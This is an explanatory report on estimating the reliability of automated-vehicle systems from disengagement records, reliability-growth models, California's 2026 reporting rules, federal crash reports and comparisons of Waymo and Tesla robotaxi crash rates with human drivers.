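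The profile is usually the larger obstacle. Public weather records show how often a city has fog, but not how many pedestrians a particular fleet meets in it, and the operator may stop its service when visibility is poor. Estimating how often finer regions occur, such as people in dark coats beside hedges, requires the fleet's camera logs. Training data are a doubtful substitute because developers normally balance the classes so that the model performs well on all of them, as Dong and colleagues note.

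An outsider with access to the detector but not the logs can still work out which operating conditions would let it meet a given target. Suppose the detector in the table may miss at most 50 pedestrians in 10,000, and the share of pedestrians it encounters in rain stays at 8%. It meets that target only if less than about 3.3% of the pedestrians it encounters are in fog. The operator could then show whether the detector meets the target by disclosing the fog share.

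## Failure records over time and reliability-growth models

A failure rate describes one version of a component, but developers keep changing the component. A reliability-growth record covers successive versions, listing the date of each failure, the software version that was running, and the miles or hours each version was in use. An engineer can use this record to estimate the current failure rate, how fast it is falling, and how much more testing it will take to reach a target.

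Public records of this kind exist for ordinary software. In 1980 John Musa of Bell Laboratories published failure data from 16 software projects, and researchers have since used the data to compare reliability-growth models. The closest equivalent for machine learning was a series of reports that companies testing automated vehicles filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). California ended the series in 2026.

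### Fitting a curve to the record

A test fleet might produce a record like this one over 200,000 miles (all the figures are invented):

| Software version | Miles driven | Failures | Failures per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 67 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 33 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 27 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 50,000 | 23 | 0.46 |

The average is 0.75 failures per thousand miles, but this combines the current version with three that the company has already replaced. A growth model uses the whole trend to estimate the current rate. The power-law model assumes that the total number of failures after t miles is

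N(t) = a × t^b

If b is 1, failures arrive at a constant rate, and if b is below 1, the rate is falling. The fleet had 100 failures in the first 100,000 miles and 150 by 200,000, so

b = ln(150/100) / ln(200,000/100,000) ≈ 0.585

The current failure rate is the slope of the curve, bN/t. This comes to 0.585 × 150/200, or about 0.44 failures per thousand miles.

Two totals are enough to calculate b, but the exact mileage at each failure gives a better estimate. If n failures occurred at mileages t_1 to t_n during a test of T miles, the standard estimate is b = n / Σ ln(T/t_i). With 150 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the current rate would be roughly 0.34 to 0.54, if the power law is the right model.

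Another widely used model, Musa-Okumoto, assumes that the failure rate λ falls exponentially with the number of failures found so far, μ:

λ = λ_0 × e^(−θμ), which gives μ(t) = ln(1 + λ_0θt) / θ

Here λ_0 is the failure rate at the start, and θ determines how much each failure found reduces it. In the invented record, the rate would halve with every 72 failures. Both models pass exactly through the totals of 100 and 150, but they give very different forecasts:

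| Estimate from the invented record | Power law | Musa-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| Current failures per 1,000 miles | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Failures in the next 100,000 miles | 40 | 34 |
| Total mileage when the rate reaches 0.1 per 1,000 miles | 7 million | 980,000 |

The two models' estimates of the current rate are too close for 150 failures to show which model is right, but their predictions of when the rate will reach 0.1 failures per thousand miles differ by a factor of seven. Growth models are therefore much more useful for estimating the failure rate now or over the next few months than for predicting when a distant target will be met.

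Both models also assume that improvement continues smoothly, which retraining does not guarantee. An engineer should therefore check each version's results separately, which requires the version column in the table.

### What companies reported to California

According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), from 2014 every company with a permit to test automated vehicles on public roads, with or without a safety driver, had to report its disengagements once a year. A disengagement is an occasion when control passes from the system to a person. The reports excluded driving on private test tracks or in other states, simulation, commercial services, and driver-assistance systems that leave a person in charge of the driving.

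According to *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* (Merkel, 2018), each company named its test vehicles and reported the miles each one drove in automated mode each month. For each disengagement, it gave the date, the time and a brief description of the reason. Merkel does not list the software version among the reported data, so outsiders could follow a company's failure rate from month to month but could not match a change in the rate to an update.

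Companies also did not report how far the fleet had driven when each disengagement occurred. The date is a poor substitute, because early testing was irregular and often took up only a small part of a month. A fleet with two disengagements a week apart might have driven 50 miles or 5,000 between them.

The meaning of "disengagement" was also loose. Merkel describes drivers taking over either after the car warns that it cannot continue safely within traffic law or, without a warning, because they decide that it is not driving safely. The California DMV's annual release mentions a technology failure "or other concern". Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation of automated mode, even a precautionary or routine one.

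Companies that followed these different descriptions could report very different rates for identical cars. Suppose drivers take over 1,000 times in 100,000 miles (invented figures). Of these takeovers, 900 are for routine reasons such as the end of a shift, 80 are precautionary, and 20 prevent the car from doing something dangerous. Counting all of them gives 10 disengagements per thousand miles. Leaving out the routine ones gives 1, and counting only those that prevented danger gives 0.2.

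Some companies may also have filtered their reports by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. The 2026 rules require companies to report system failures whatever a simulation predicts, which suggests that the regulator saw this filtering as a problem. The regulator also warned that it did not intend the disengagement reports for comparing companies. Comparing a company with its own past is safer only if the company has kept the same definition.

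### What researchers found in the reports

Merkel tested whether standard reliability-growth models fit the data. He used data from two of the 20 companies that filed for 2017, Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. Waymo had driven over 1.4 million miles in California since 2014, and Cruise about 141,000 since 2015. The others had each driven fewer than 10,000 miles.

Analysts usually fit a growth model by finding the parameters that make the observed gaps between failures most probable. The reports did not give those gaps, so Merkel added up the miles and disengagements month by month and fitted curves to the running totals by least squares. He compared the Musa-Okumoto model with the S-shaped Gompertz model. In an S-shaped model, testers find failures slowly at first, then faster as they gain experience, and then slowly again as the count approaches a fixed total.

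| Typical error of the fitted curve | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Musa-Okumoto, all months | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Gompertz, all months | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| Musa-Okumoto, fitted to the first two-thirds of the months | 2.9 | 2.8 |

The Musa-Okumoto model fitted the disengagement data for both Waymo and Cruise better than the Gompertz model did. Merkel then fitted Musa-Okumoto to the first two-thirds of the months and compared its predictions with the remaining data. The model predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise, though Merkel judged both forecasts broadly consistent with the data. The fitting software found no plausible Gompertz curve for the shorter records.

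These results are weaker evidence than the small errors suggest. Each running total includes all the earlier months, so almost any smooth rising curve will follow the points fairly closely. An unusually bad month also raises every later total, so the errors are not independent, and Merkel's confidence intervals, already wide for the forecasts, are probably still too narrow.

In 2019 Zhao and colleagues took a more cautious approach with 51 months of Waymo data containing 528 disengagements. They ran eight growth models and checked how well each had forecast the next disengagement, instead of choosing one model in advance. Because the data lacked the distance at which each disengagement occurred, they placed each month's disengagements at random points within that month's mileage. They repeated this several times to see whether the placement affected the results.

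After each disengagement, every model predicted the median distance to the next one, which the actual distance had an even chance of exceeding. Goel-Okumoto gave the most optimistic predictions of the models shown, while Littlewood and Littlewood-Verrall gave more pessimistic ones.

Zhao and colleagues checked the models for bias by comparing their predicted probabilities with what happened. If a model is well calibrated, for example, half of the disengagements should come before the predicted median distance and a tenth before the predicted 10th percentile. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, and Musa-Okumoto was the best calibrated.

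They then used the past errors to correct the forecasts, a step called recalibration. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that the next disengagement will come within 5,000 miles, but 70% of earlier disengagements came within the distance to which it had given a 50% chance. Recalibration changes the forecast for 5,000 miles to 70%. Recalibration greatly reduced the bias of most models and brought their predictions closer together, although it made Musa-Okumoto slightly too pessimistic.

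A well-calibrated model can still make vague predictions, so Zhao and colleagues also compared the probability density each model had assigned to the observed distance. After every disengagement, they divided one model's density by another's and multiplied the ratios. This makes small but consistent advantages easy to see, since a density that is 5% higher each time gives a product of about 130 after 100 disengagements. After the 400th disengagement, four recalibrated models performed about equally well, and all four did better than Goel-Okumoto.

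Under the four models, the median distance to Waymo's next disengagement is about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If the disengagement rate is constant, a median of 7,500 miles corresponds to an average of about 10,800. The median is probably the most trustworthy estimate from the California reports, because it depends least on the choice of model. However, it only estimates how often Waymo's drivers took over and Waymo reported it.

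Min and colleagues (2022) studied disengagements of cars from Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox from December 2017 to November 2019. They treated these as repeated events in individual cars, and compared the usual software-reliability curves with a more flexible one that does not fix the shape of the trend in advance. A flexible curve can show that improvement has stopped or reversed, which the Musa-Okumoto model cannot, because its failure rate can only fall. Their method also tests whether cars from the same company differ in how often they disengage. The missing distances and loose definitions affect this study as much as the others.

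Merkel hoped that growth models could use the record of earlier versions to estimate the reliability of the current one, and so avoid the enormous mileage that Kalra and Paddock had calculated. They can do this for disengagements because disengagements are frequent. Waymo had one per 10,800 miles, which made them more than 8,000 times as common as deaths in ordinary American traffic. To estimate the death rate from disengagements, an assessor would have to know what share of them would otherwise have ended in a death, and whether that share stays the same as the software improves. None of the three studies estimates that share. For claims about deaths, Zhao and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference instead.

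### Whether fewer disengagements mean safer cars

Merkel gives two reasons for using disengagements as a measure of progress. First, disengagements must become very rare before a car can run without a driver, since passengers are unlikely to accept situations in which a trained test driver would have taken over. Second, disengagements plausibly become rarer roughly in step with the accidents that the system would cause if nobody intervened. But the disengagement rate can fall for several other reasons.

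The disengagement rate can also change because the cars drive in different places. Suppose a car has one disengagement per thousand miles in a city and 0.1 on motorways (invented figures). If the company reduces the share of city driving from 80% to 20%, the overall rate drops from 0.82 to 0.28 without any change to the software. Similarly, a company that moves on to harder roads could see its rate rise even though its software has improved. Merkel expects companies to start in easy conditions, add bad weather and heavy traffic later, and return to places where the car had problems to check whether a fix has worked.

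Waymo was also moving much of its road testing to Arizona, where companies did not have to disclose disengagements, and it ran many tests in simulation and on a private track. Faults found in all this testing presumably led to improvements in the Californian cars. The reports therefore reflect some of the results of this testing but not the amount, so a growth curve based on Californian miles could be misleading about how much testing another company would need.

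Zhao and colleagues point out that safety drivers are also likely to change as a system improves, trusting it more and paying less attention, which makes them less able to take over when needed. Suppose 100 doubtful situations arise in 100,000 miles, and ten of them are dangerous. An alert driver takes over in all 100. A driver who trusts the car takes over in 30, including eight of the dangerous ones. Disengagements are 70% lower with the second driver, but that driver fails to take over in two dangerous situations.

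Companies can also deliberately lower the number of disengagements. Merkel warns that if a regulator required a low disengagement rate for approval, companies might change their software or tell drivers not to take over in marginal cases. Zhao and colleagues argue that treating the rate as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous, partly because it rewards companies for lowering the rate instead of improving the car.

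Accident data are inconclusive. According to Merkel, an earlier study found that accidents involving Waymo's test cars rose in proportion to the distance driven, so the accident rate did not fall even as disengagements became rarer. He does not conclude from this that the cars had failed to improve. There were few accidents, other drivers caused some of them, and the safety drivers probably prevented many more.

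The falling rate is reasonable evidence that Waymo's test drivers had to take over less often on the roads they drove. To show that the cars themselves had become safer, Waymo would have to run old and new versions on the same routes, with drivers who do not know which version they are testing. It could also ask reviewers to judge recordings of the disengagements without knowing the version. Only Waymo has the cars and recordings to do this.

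### What replaced the disengagement reports

The last annual release covers the year to 30 November 2025, during which companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles. On 28 April 2026 California approved new rules that drop the disengagement reports (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The regulator said disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It agreed with companies that drivers often take over for routine reasons and that other measures are more closely connected to safety.

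This objection is largely right, and researchers with no stake in the outcome had raised parts of it years earlier. But the companies arguing against the reports were the ones that filed them, and they had also opposed a proposal to expand disengagement reporting. The regulator could have kept the reports and tightened the definition.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the new requirements for testing, and the *Final Statement of Reasons* describes those for commercial services, which operate under deployment permits. Which reports a company files depends on its permit:

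| Report | What a company has to report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Commercial deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | The driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, for Level 3 vehicles |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops and a person has to intervene to get it moving | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, for Level 4 and 5 vehicles |
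| Hard braking | The system brakes harder than a set threshold | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Vehicle miles | Distance driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

A Level 3 vehicle needs a person ready to take over, while Level 4 and 5 vehicles can bring themselves to a safe stop. The companies must also report collisions to the state.

For each system failure during testing, a company gives the date, time and place, and describes the cause in plain language. The categories of cause include software, hardware, weather and the actions of other road users. A report of an immobilisation also identifies the vehicle and states how long it was stopped, how people tried to move it, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on railway tracks.

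A braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) and brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second. It counts only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The company reports what kind of object the system was braking for, how far away it was and how fast the car was closing on it.

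The new reports on testing become compulsory 120 days after the rules take effect. If the rules took effect on the day they were approved, the reports became compulsory on 26 August 2026. Reports on failures, immobilisations and miles are due around the middle of the following month, and reports on braking are due by the 30th. A company's first braking report starts 60 days after it receives its permit.

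The rules no longer require the next annual report, which would have covered disengagements from December 2025 onwards. The public record may therefore contain neither disengagement reports nor routine monthly reports of system failures for almost nine months, until late August 2026.

### What the change gains and loses

The most important gain is that commercial services must now report their mileage to the California DMV every quarter, along with their immobilisations or system failures. Under the old rules, a company's disengagement reports stopped covering its cars once they operated under a deployment permit, so the public record was weakest for the cars that carried paying passengers.

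The braking reports are also useful because their threshold is a physical measurement, which leaves companies little freedom in deciding what counts. The permitted answers for the object include "no recognized object", which could help reveal ghost braking, the kind of false alarm that SMIRK's developers worried about. If one fleet often brakes hard without a reason and another does not, the difference is likely to be real.

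However, the threshold of 35 miles per hour excludes many of the streets where people walk. The regulator limited the reports to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. A detector that sees a pedestrian too late on a 25-mile-per-hour street may make the car brake hard without producing a report. If the detector misses the pedestrian altogether, the car does not brake, so there is no braking event to report on any road. A company could also reduce its count by making its cars less likely to brake, which would reduce braking for false alarms but could be dangerous when a person is in the road.

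Companies still have discretion in how they report system failures. If a driver takes over because the car did not notice a cyclist, the company has to decide whether the system malfunctioned or the driver was just being careful. The definition includes cases where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", so a strict reading would cover the cyclist. A company that reads it more loosely could leave out the perception errors that matter most for a machine-learning component.

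Counting only serious events also makes trends harder to detect. Suppose a fleet used to report 100 disengagements a year, ten of them system failures, and it drives the same distance the next year. If disengagements fall to 50, a drop that large is extremely unlikely to be due to chance. If system failures fall from ten to five, there is about a 7% chance of seeing five or fewer even if the true rate is still ten a year.

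New companies will have especially little failure data. The rules for cars and other light vehicles require at least 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, and at least 50,000 more without one, before a company can apply to run a commercial service. At Waymo's estimated rate, a fleet would have about five disengagements in 50,000 miles, and probably fewer system failures, which is too few to fit a meaningful growth curve.

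Other weaknesses of the old reports remain. Companies still report mileage by month but not the distance at each failure, although Merkel explained in 2018 how adding that figure would allow better estimates. They also do not routinely report the software version. The California DMV can ask for it when investigating an incident, but fitting a growth model requires it for all driving, including miles without failures. The DMV also dropped a proposal to require permit applicants to explain the cause of each hard-braking event and what they did about it, because collecting this information would take too much work. Without it, an outsider can see a rate fall but cannot tell whether a particular fix was responsible.

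If companies had reported both disengagements and system failures for one year, researchers could have worked out how the two are related and linked the trends before and after the break in the series. Companies that still have their driving logs could make this possible now by reclassifying their 2025 disengagements under the new definition.

### Whether the new data will be public

The regulator published the disengagement reports every year. Its February and April 2026 announcements describe the new measures but contain no promise to publish the results. Under the new rules, companies that submit data must supply a redacted version that protects confidential business information, and must justify the redactions. This version "may be subject to disclosure" under the California Public Records Act.

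Outsiders may therefore be able to obtain the data on request, but regular publication would be much better. A researcher might have to make repeated requests to build a continuous series, and companies might redact different fields. If a company withheld its mileage, its failure counts would be of little use. The regulator could publish the reports each month with the confidential fields removed, which would be technically easy because companies file them as CSV files in a standard format.

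### Records for other machine-learning products

No comparable public record seems to exist for any other kind of machine-learning product. When Zheng and colleagues collected reliability data for DR-AIR, California's test cars were the only source they could include that recorded both repeated failures in real use and the amount of use. Language-model developers publish benchmark scores for successive versions, but these are not failure rates in use.

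A chat service could produce a better record than California's. Its operator knows which version answered each request and how many requests each version received, the two facts most often missing for cars. Failures are harder to count, because a wrong answer does not interrupt a conversation as a disengagement interrupts a drive, and many users never notice it. The operator could have reviewers check a random sample of answers from each version against a fixed definition of failure. If they checked 10,000 answers per version, they could usually detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1.5%. If the operator published the number of requests, the sample size and the number of failures found, an outsider could calculate the trend without seeing any conversations.

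## Crash reports from automated vehicles

A crash is better evidence of harm than a disengagement. Since 2021, American companies have had to report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, which publishes most of what it receives. But NHTSA does not collect mileage, so anyone calculating a crash rate has to find the mileage elsewhere, and the rate depends heavily on which mileage they choose.

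### What companies have to report

The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. The order applies only to the manufacturers and operators it names, of which there are 106 according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation.

The reporting deadlines depend on the crash and the kind of system. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road all the time.

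| What happened in the crash | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Within five days | Not required |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | Not required |
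| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | Not required |

A crash counts if the system was on at any time during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. It can count even if the automated vehicle touched nothing, as long as the vehicle may have contributed to the crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that strayed onto a motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025 and stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo had to report the crash even though nothing had hit its car.

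The 2025 amendment relaxed the reporting rules. Companies previously had one day to report any crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* says this forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while NHTSA often took several days to follow up. Companies also had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however small. Now an operator need not report a crash in which another car bumps into its stationary robotaxi, causing $500 of damage and no injuries.

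This makes counts from different years hard to compare. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The rise from 2024 to 2025 came as Waymo put more cars on the road. The 2026 crashes were all reported under the narrower rule. In 82 of them the Waymo was standing still, and the new threshold reduces the number of such crashes that are reported.

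### What the public can see, and what may be missing

NHTSA updates its public files every month and posts them on its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The files include the company, the vehicle model, the type of road, the object hit and a written account of the crash. NHTSA removes personal information, such as the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number.

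Companies may claim confidentiality for the three fields an assessor would probably want most: the automation version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

Even a detailed crash account can leave much out. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from Atlanta in September 2026. The Waymo was waiting at a red light in a left-turn lane when a car pulled into the lane and hit it from behind. A passenger alleged a moderate injury. The account confirms that the automated system was on, but it doesn't give the other car's speed or how long the Waymo had been stopped.

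Some crashes may never reach the database, because a company has to report only those it has notice of. Consumer Reports cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other from federal investigators after a month. Ford had a programme that collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed it to transmit crash data.

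NHTSA replied that notice already covers information from any source, including news reports and customer complaints. This does not answer the objection, because a company can still avoid notice by not looking for crashes. NHTSA also warns that a manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes because it hears about more of them. Crash counts for different brands of driver assistance are therefore a poor guide to which is safer. The problem is smaller for robotaxis, because their operators monitor their fleets closely.

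California collects its own collision reports. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a paper for a legislative hearing, explains that the earlier reporting requirement covered only vehicles under testing permits, although companies also submitted reports from commercial services. The 2026 rules cover vehicles under every permit and use the federal format. The rules will stay in force even if the federal government drops its own requirement.

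### Which miles belong with which crashes

Several organisations that commented on the federal order in 2026 wanted changes to what companies report. NHTSA declined to add mileage because it considers the order an early-warning system for finding defects, not a way to compare technologies. The agency can ask a company for mileage during an investigation. Its position is reasonable for a regulator looking for defects, but insurers and researchers have no such power to obtain mileage.

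The Assembly's paper gives crash and mileage figures that readers could easily combine into a wrong crash rate. It reports 927 crashes across the country in the previous twelve months and, a paragraph earlier, more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025. The crashes come from every state and include commercial services, while the miles cover only testing in California. Dividing the crashes by the miles would therefore give a misleading rate of 103 crashes per million miles, or one every 9,700 miles.

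No public source gives the matching mileage, which would include every mile that the reporting companies' automated systems drove in the United States during the same twelve months, in testing and in commercial service. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo alone probably drove more than 100 million miles between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, a pace of about 170 million a year. Dividing the 927 crashes by that annual mileage gives about 5.5 per million miles, 19 times fewer. This is still not a proper rate, because the crashes include other companies' vehicles while the miles are Waymo's alone.

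Researchers can avoid the problem by starting from a mileage figure and then selecting only the crashes that belong to it:

| Mileage | What it covers | Crashes to count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | Testing in California by all companies, December 2024 to November 2025 | Those of test vehicles in California in that year |
| 68.6 million | Waymo in Phoenix, to December 2025 | Waymo's in Phoenix over the same period |
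| 53.5 million | Waymo in San Francisco, to December 2025 | Waymo's in San Francisco over the same period |
| Over 100 million (estimate) | Waymo everywhere, August 2025 to March 2026 | Waymo's nationwide in those months |

*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that the city totals come from Waymo. If California publishes its new quarterly mileage reports, they could provide a similar figure for other commercial operators.

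### Driverless cars and ride-hail drivers in San Francisco

Comparing automated vehicles with human drivers requires crash rates for both under similar conditions. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) attempted this for Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, presented at ESREL, a European conference on safety and reliability. All three work for JHP, a German company, rather than a robotaxi operator.

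Jäger and colleagues took their human benchmark from ride-hail drivers in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018. Researchers from two universities, General Motors and its robotaxi subsidiary Cruise had recorded 5.6 million miles of driving, excluding faster roads such as those with limits above 35 miles per hour. The drivers had one crash every 15,414 miles, and one with a meaningful risk of injury every 85,027 miles. Because one party is usually to blame for a two-vehicle crash, Jäger and colleagues doubled these distances to estimate how often a human driver causes one. They estimated that a driver causes a crash every 30,829 miles, and one with a meaningful risk of injury every 170,054 miles.

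For Waymo, the study found 21 collision reports from March 2022 to February 2024 and 1.24 million driverless miles. Based on the reports, it judged Waymo to be at fault in five collisions, of which at most two carried a meaningful risk of injury. Human drivers who cause such a crash every 170,054 miles would average 7.3 over the same distance, with a 2.4% chance of causing two or fewer. The study therefore concludes with 97.6% confidence that Waymo's cars were at least as reliable as the human drivers. If only one of the crashes carried a meaningful risk of injury, the confidence rises to 99.4%.

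That result depends on a few difficult judgements. If a stricter reader judged that a third crash posed a risk of injury, the confidence would fall to 93%, below the usual 95%. Jäger and colleagues say the reports were often imprecise and did not give speeds. In one case the car hit cardboard debris, and they could not tell whether the car would have recognised a person or an animal in the same place.

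The comparison is more reliable if it ignores fault. Waymo had 21 crashes, or one every 59,000 miles, which is about a quarter of the ride-hail drivers' rate. Some of those crashes may have happened during driving that the mileage data doesn't cover, which would make Waymo's rate look higher than it was. The mileage came from California's annual disengagement reports, which stop at the end of November and exclude commercial service, while the crash reports ran to February.

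Jäger and colleagues also analysed why safety drivers took over from Waymo's test cars, which relates more closely to the learned components. Among cars that entered service around 2021, disengagements blamed on software rose at first and fell significantly after about six months. The rate of disengagements blamed on perception, where the cameras, lidar or radar failed to detect objects accurately, was almost constant after a car's first 100 days and increased once the car had driven more than 18,000 miles. The researchers could not tell whether the perception system had failed to improve or the cars had moved to harder streets, because they did not know which software versions the cars were running.

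### Waymo's figures and an outside check

Waymo has driven far more miles than this study covered, and it publishes its own comparisons. It estimates that, through the end of 2025, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, 83% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

In Phoenix, Waymo reports 0.58 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 1.98. Over 68.6 million miles, that is about 40 crashes, compared with 136 at the human rate. For crashes causing death or serious injury, the rates are 0.01 and 0.10 per million miles, or one crash compared with about seven. If Waymo's true rate were the human one, the chance of so few serious crashes would be less than 1%, but one more would double its reported rate.

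In September 2026, Waymo reported a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Two months earlier, Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) had reported a smaller overall difference and less favourable results in Austin. An average across cities, like one across fleets, can hide a poor result in one of them.

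A journalist at Understanding AI read the reports of 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that had caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, in 12 another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo from another direction, and in 12 someone ran into a moving Waymo. The journalist thought Waymo probably could not have prevented most of the 78. Where its cars did contribute, they had nearly always been too cautious, for example by stopping in the wrong place.

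Using the estimate of 100 million miles, the 78 crashes amount to fewer than 0.8 per million miles. That fits Waymo's claims reasonably well, since the Phoenix benchmark for injury crashes alone is 1.98. But Waymo wrote the reports, so the review tests its statistics better than its accounts of who was at fault.

A car that is hit from behind can still be at fault. In 2023 NHTSA investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked hard without good reason and other vehicles ran into them. It closed the investigation in 2024, after Cruise had changed the software. Of the 48 rear-end crashes in the review, 24 happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, where it is hard to blame. Another 13 happened while the Waymo was moving, and judging fault in those would require its braking record.

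### What can shift the comparison

Under-reporting makes human drivers look safer than they are. A robotaxi company has to report even an alleged injury, while people often settle minor crashes without calling the police. According to DonanımHaber's *Tesla'nın robotaksileri insan sürücülerden daha fazla kaza yapıyor olabilir*, an article on a Turkish technology site, Tesla reported nine robotaxi crashes in Austin over roughly 500,000 miles in 2025. Human drivers have about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, so Tesla's rate looks nine times as high. Including unreported crashes raises the human rate to about one per 200,000 miles and lowers the ratio to 3.6.

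With only nine crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 6.8, allowing only for chance. Some of the crashes were minor, including contact with a fixed object in a car park, which many human drivers would never mention. But every Tesla carried a safety monitor, who may have prevented other crashes.

Jäger and colleagues had the same problem with their own benchmark, because one of the two ride-hail fleets had not recorded every crash. They repeated part of the calculation using only that fleet, which lowers the human crash rate to one every 27,600 miles. Waymo's 21 crashes would still be only about half as many per mile. In Phoenix, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would disappear only if the human benchmark were more than three times too high, so moderate errors in correcting for missing reports would change the size of the advantage but not reverse it.

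Road mix is harder to correct for. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, and Jäger and colleagues matched the city, the type of service and, roughly, the speed limits. This removes the largest differences, but Jäger and colleagues acknowledge that risk still varies with traffic, light and weather, even within a well-defined domain. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that current data reflect limited operating conditions. The results apply to the streets and hours in which the cars drove, and much less to snow or to motorways, where Waymo paused its service in May 2026 because of problems around construction sites.

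The choice of which crashes to count also matters. In 43% of Waymo's collisions, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Including these collisions adds plenty of data about minor damage, but counting only serious injuries leaves very few events. Crashes in which an airbag deploys are a useful compromise because they are fairly common and do not depend on whether someone reports pain.

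Injury counts have their own bias because an empty robotaxi has no occupants to injure. Waymo carried passengers for only 32.3 million of the 61.5 million miles it drove between 2023 and September 2025. If a third of injury crashes hurt only people inside the fleet's own vehicle (an invented share), a fleet that drives empty for 47% of its miles would have about 16% fewer injury crashes than an equally safe fleet that always carries someone. This effect is far too small to explain an 82% reduction, but a careful comparison should allow for it.

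| Fleet | Miles | Outcome | Human benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, San Francisco (Jäger and colleagues) | 1.24 million | At-fault crashes with a risk of injury | One per 170,054 miles | At most two, where human drivers would cause 7.3 |
| Waymo, Phoenix (Waymo's figures) | 68.6 million | Any injury | 1.98 per million miles | 0.58 per million miles |
| Waymo, Phoenix (Waymo's figures) | 68.6 million | Serious injury or death | 0.10 per million miles | 0.01 per million miles |
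| Tesla, Austin, with safety monitors (DonanımHaber) | 0.5 million | All reported crashes | One per 200,000 miles, including unreported crashes | 3.6 times the human rate |

None of these fleets has driven enough to settle the question of deaths, which by the earlier calculation takes 275 million miles without one.

### Two crashes in detail

In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to an account of the federal investigation quoted in the Assembly's paper, a diagnostic function in the car compared position data. Computers store most fractions approximately, so two calculations of the same position can differ slightly. The function could mistake this harmless difference for a real location error. The automated system then shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

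A database entry would show only that the car had hit a fixed object, which might suggest that its perception had failed. The investigation points to ordinary diagnostic code instead, so retraining a detector would not have prevented a repeat. With this finding, other developers can check their own software for the same mistake. The case also shows why the 30-second rule matters, because the system was already off at impact. Pony.ai corrected the code, and NHTSA accepted the repair for the three recalled cars.

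The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service also looks different in a short summary. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. California took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver.

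Anyone who saw only the first part would reasonably blame the human driver, but the second part was a serious failure of the automated system. Jäger and colleagues and the reviewer at Understanding AI had to assign blame from written reports, so an omission like this could have changed their results without their noticing. An investigator with the full recording would not have to rely on the company's choice of where the event ended.

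### What an assessor of a component still lacks

The federal order does not require companies to submit perception output, a record of which objects the system had recognised at each moment, where it placed them and how fast it estimated they were moving. An assessor needs this record to tell which part of the system failed. If an automated car hits a cyclist at a junction, for example, the crash report could be identical whether the detector missed the cyclist, the tracking software lost them behind a van, or the planner predicted that they would stop.

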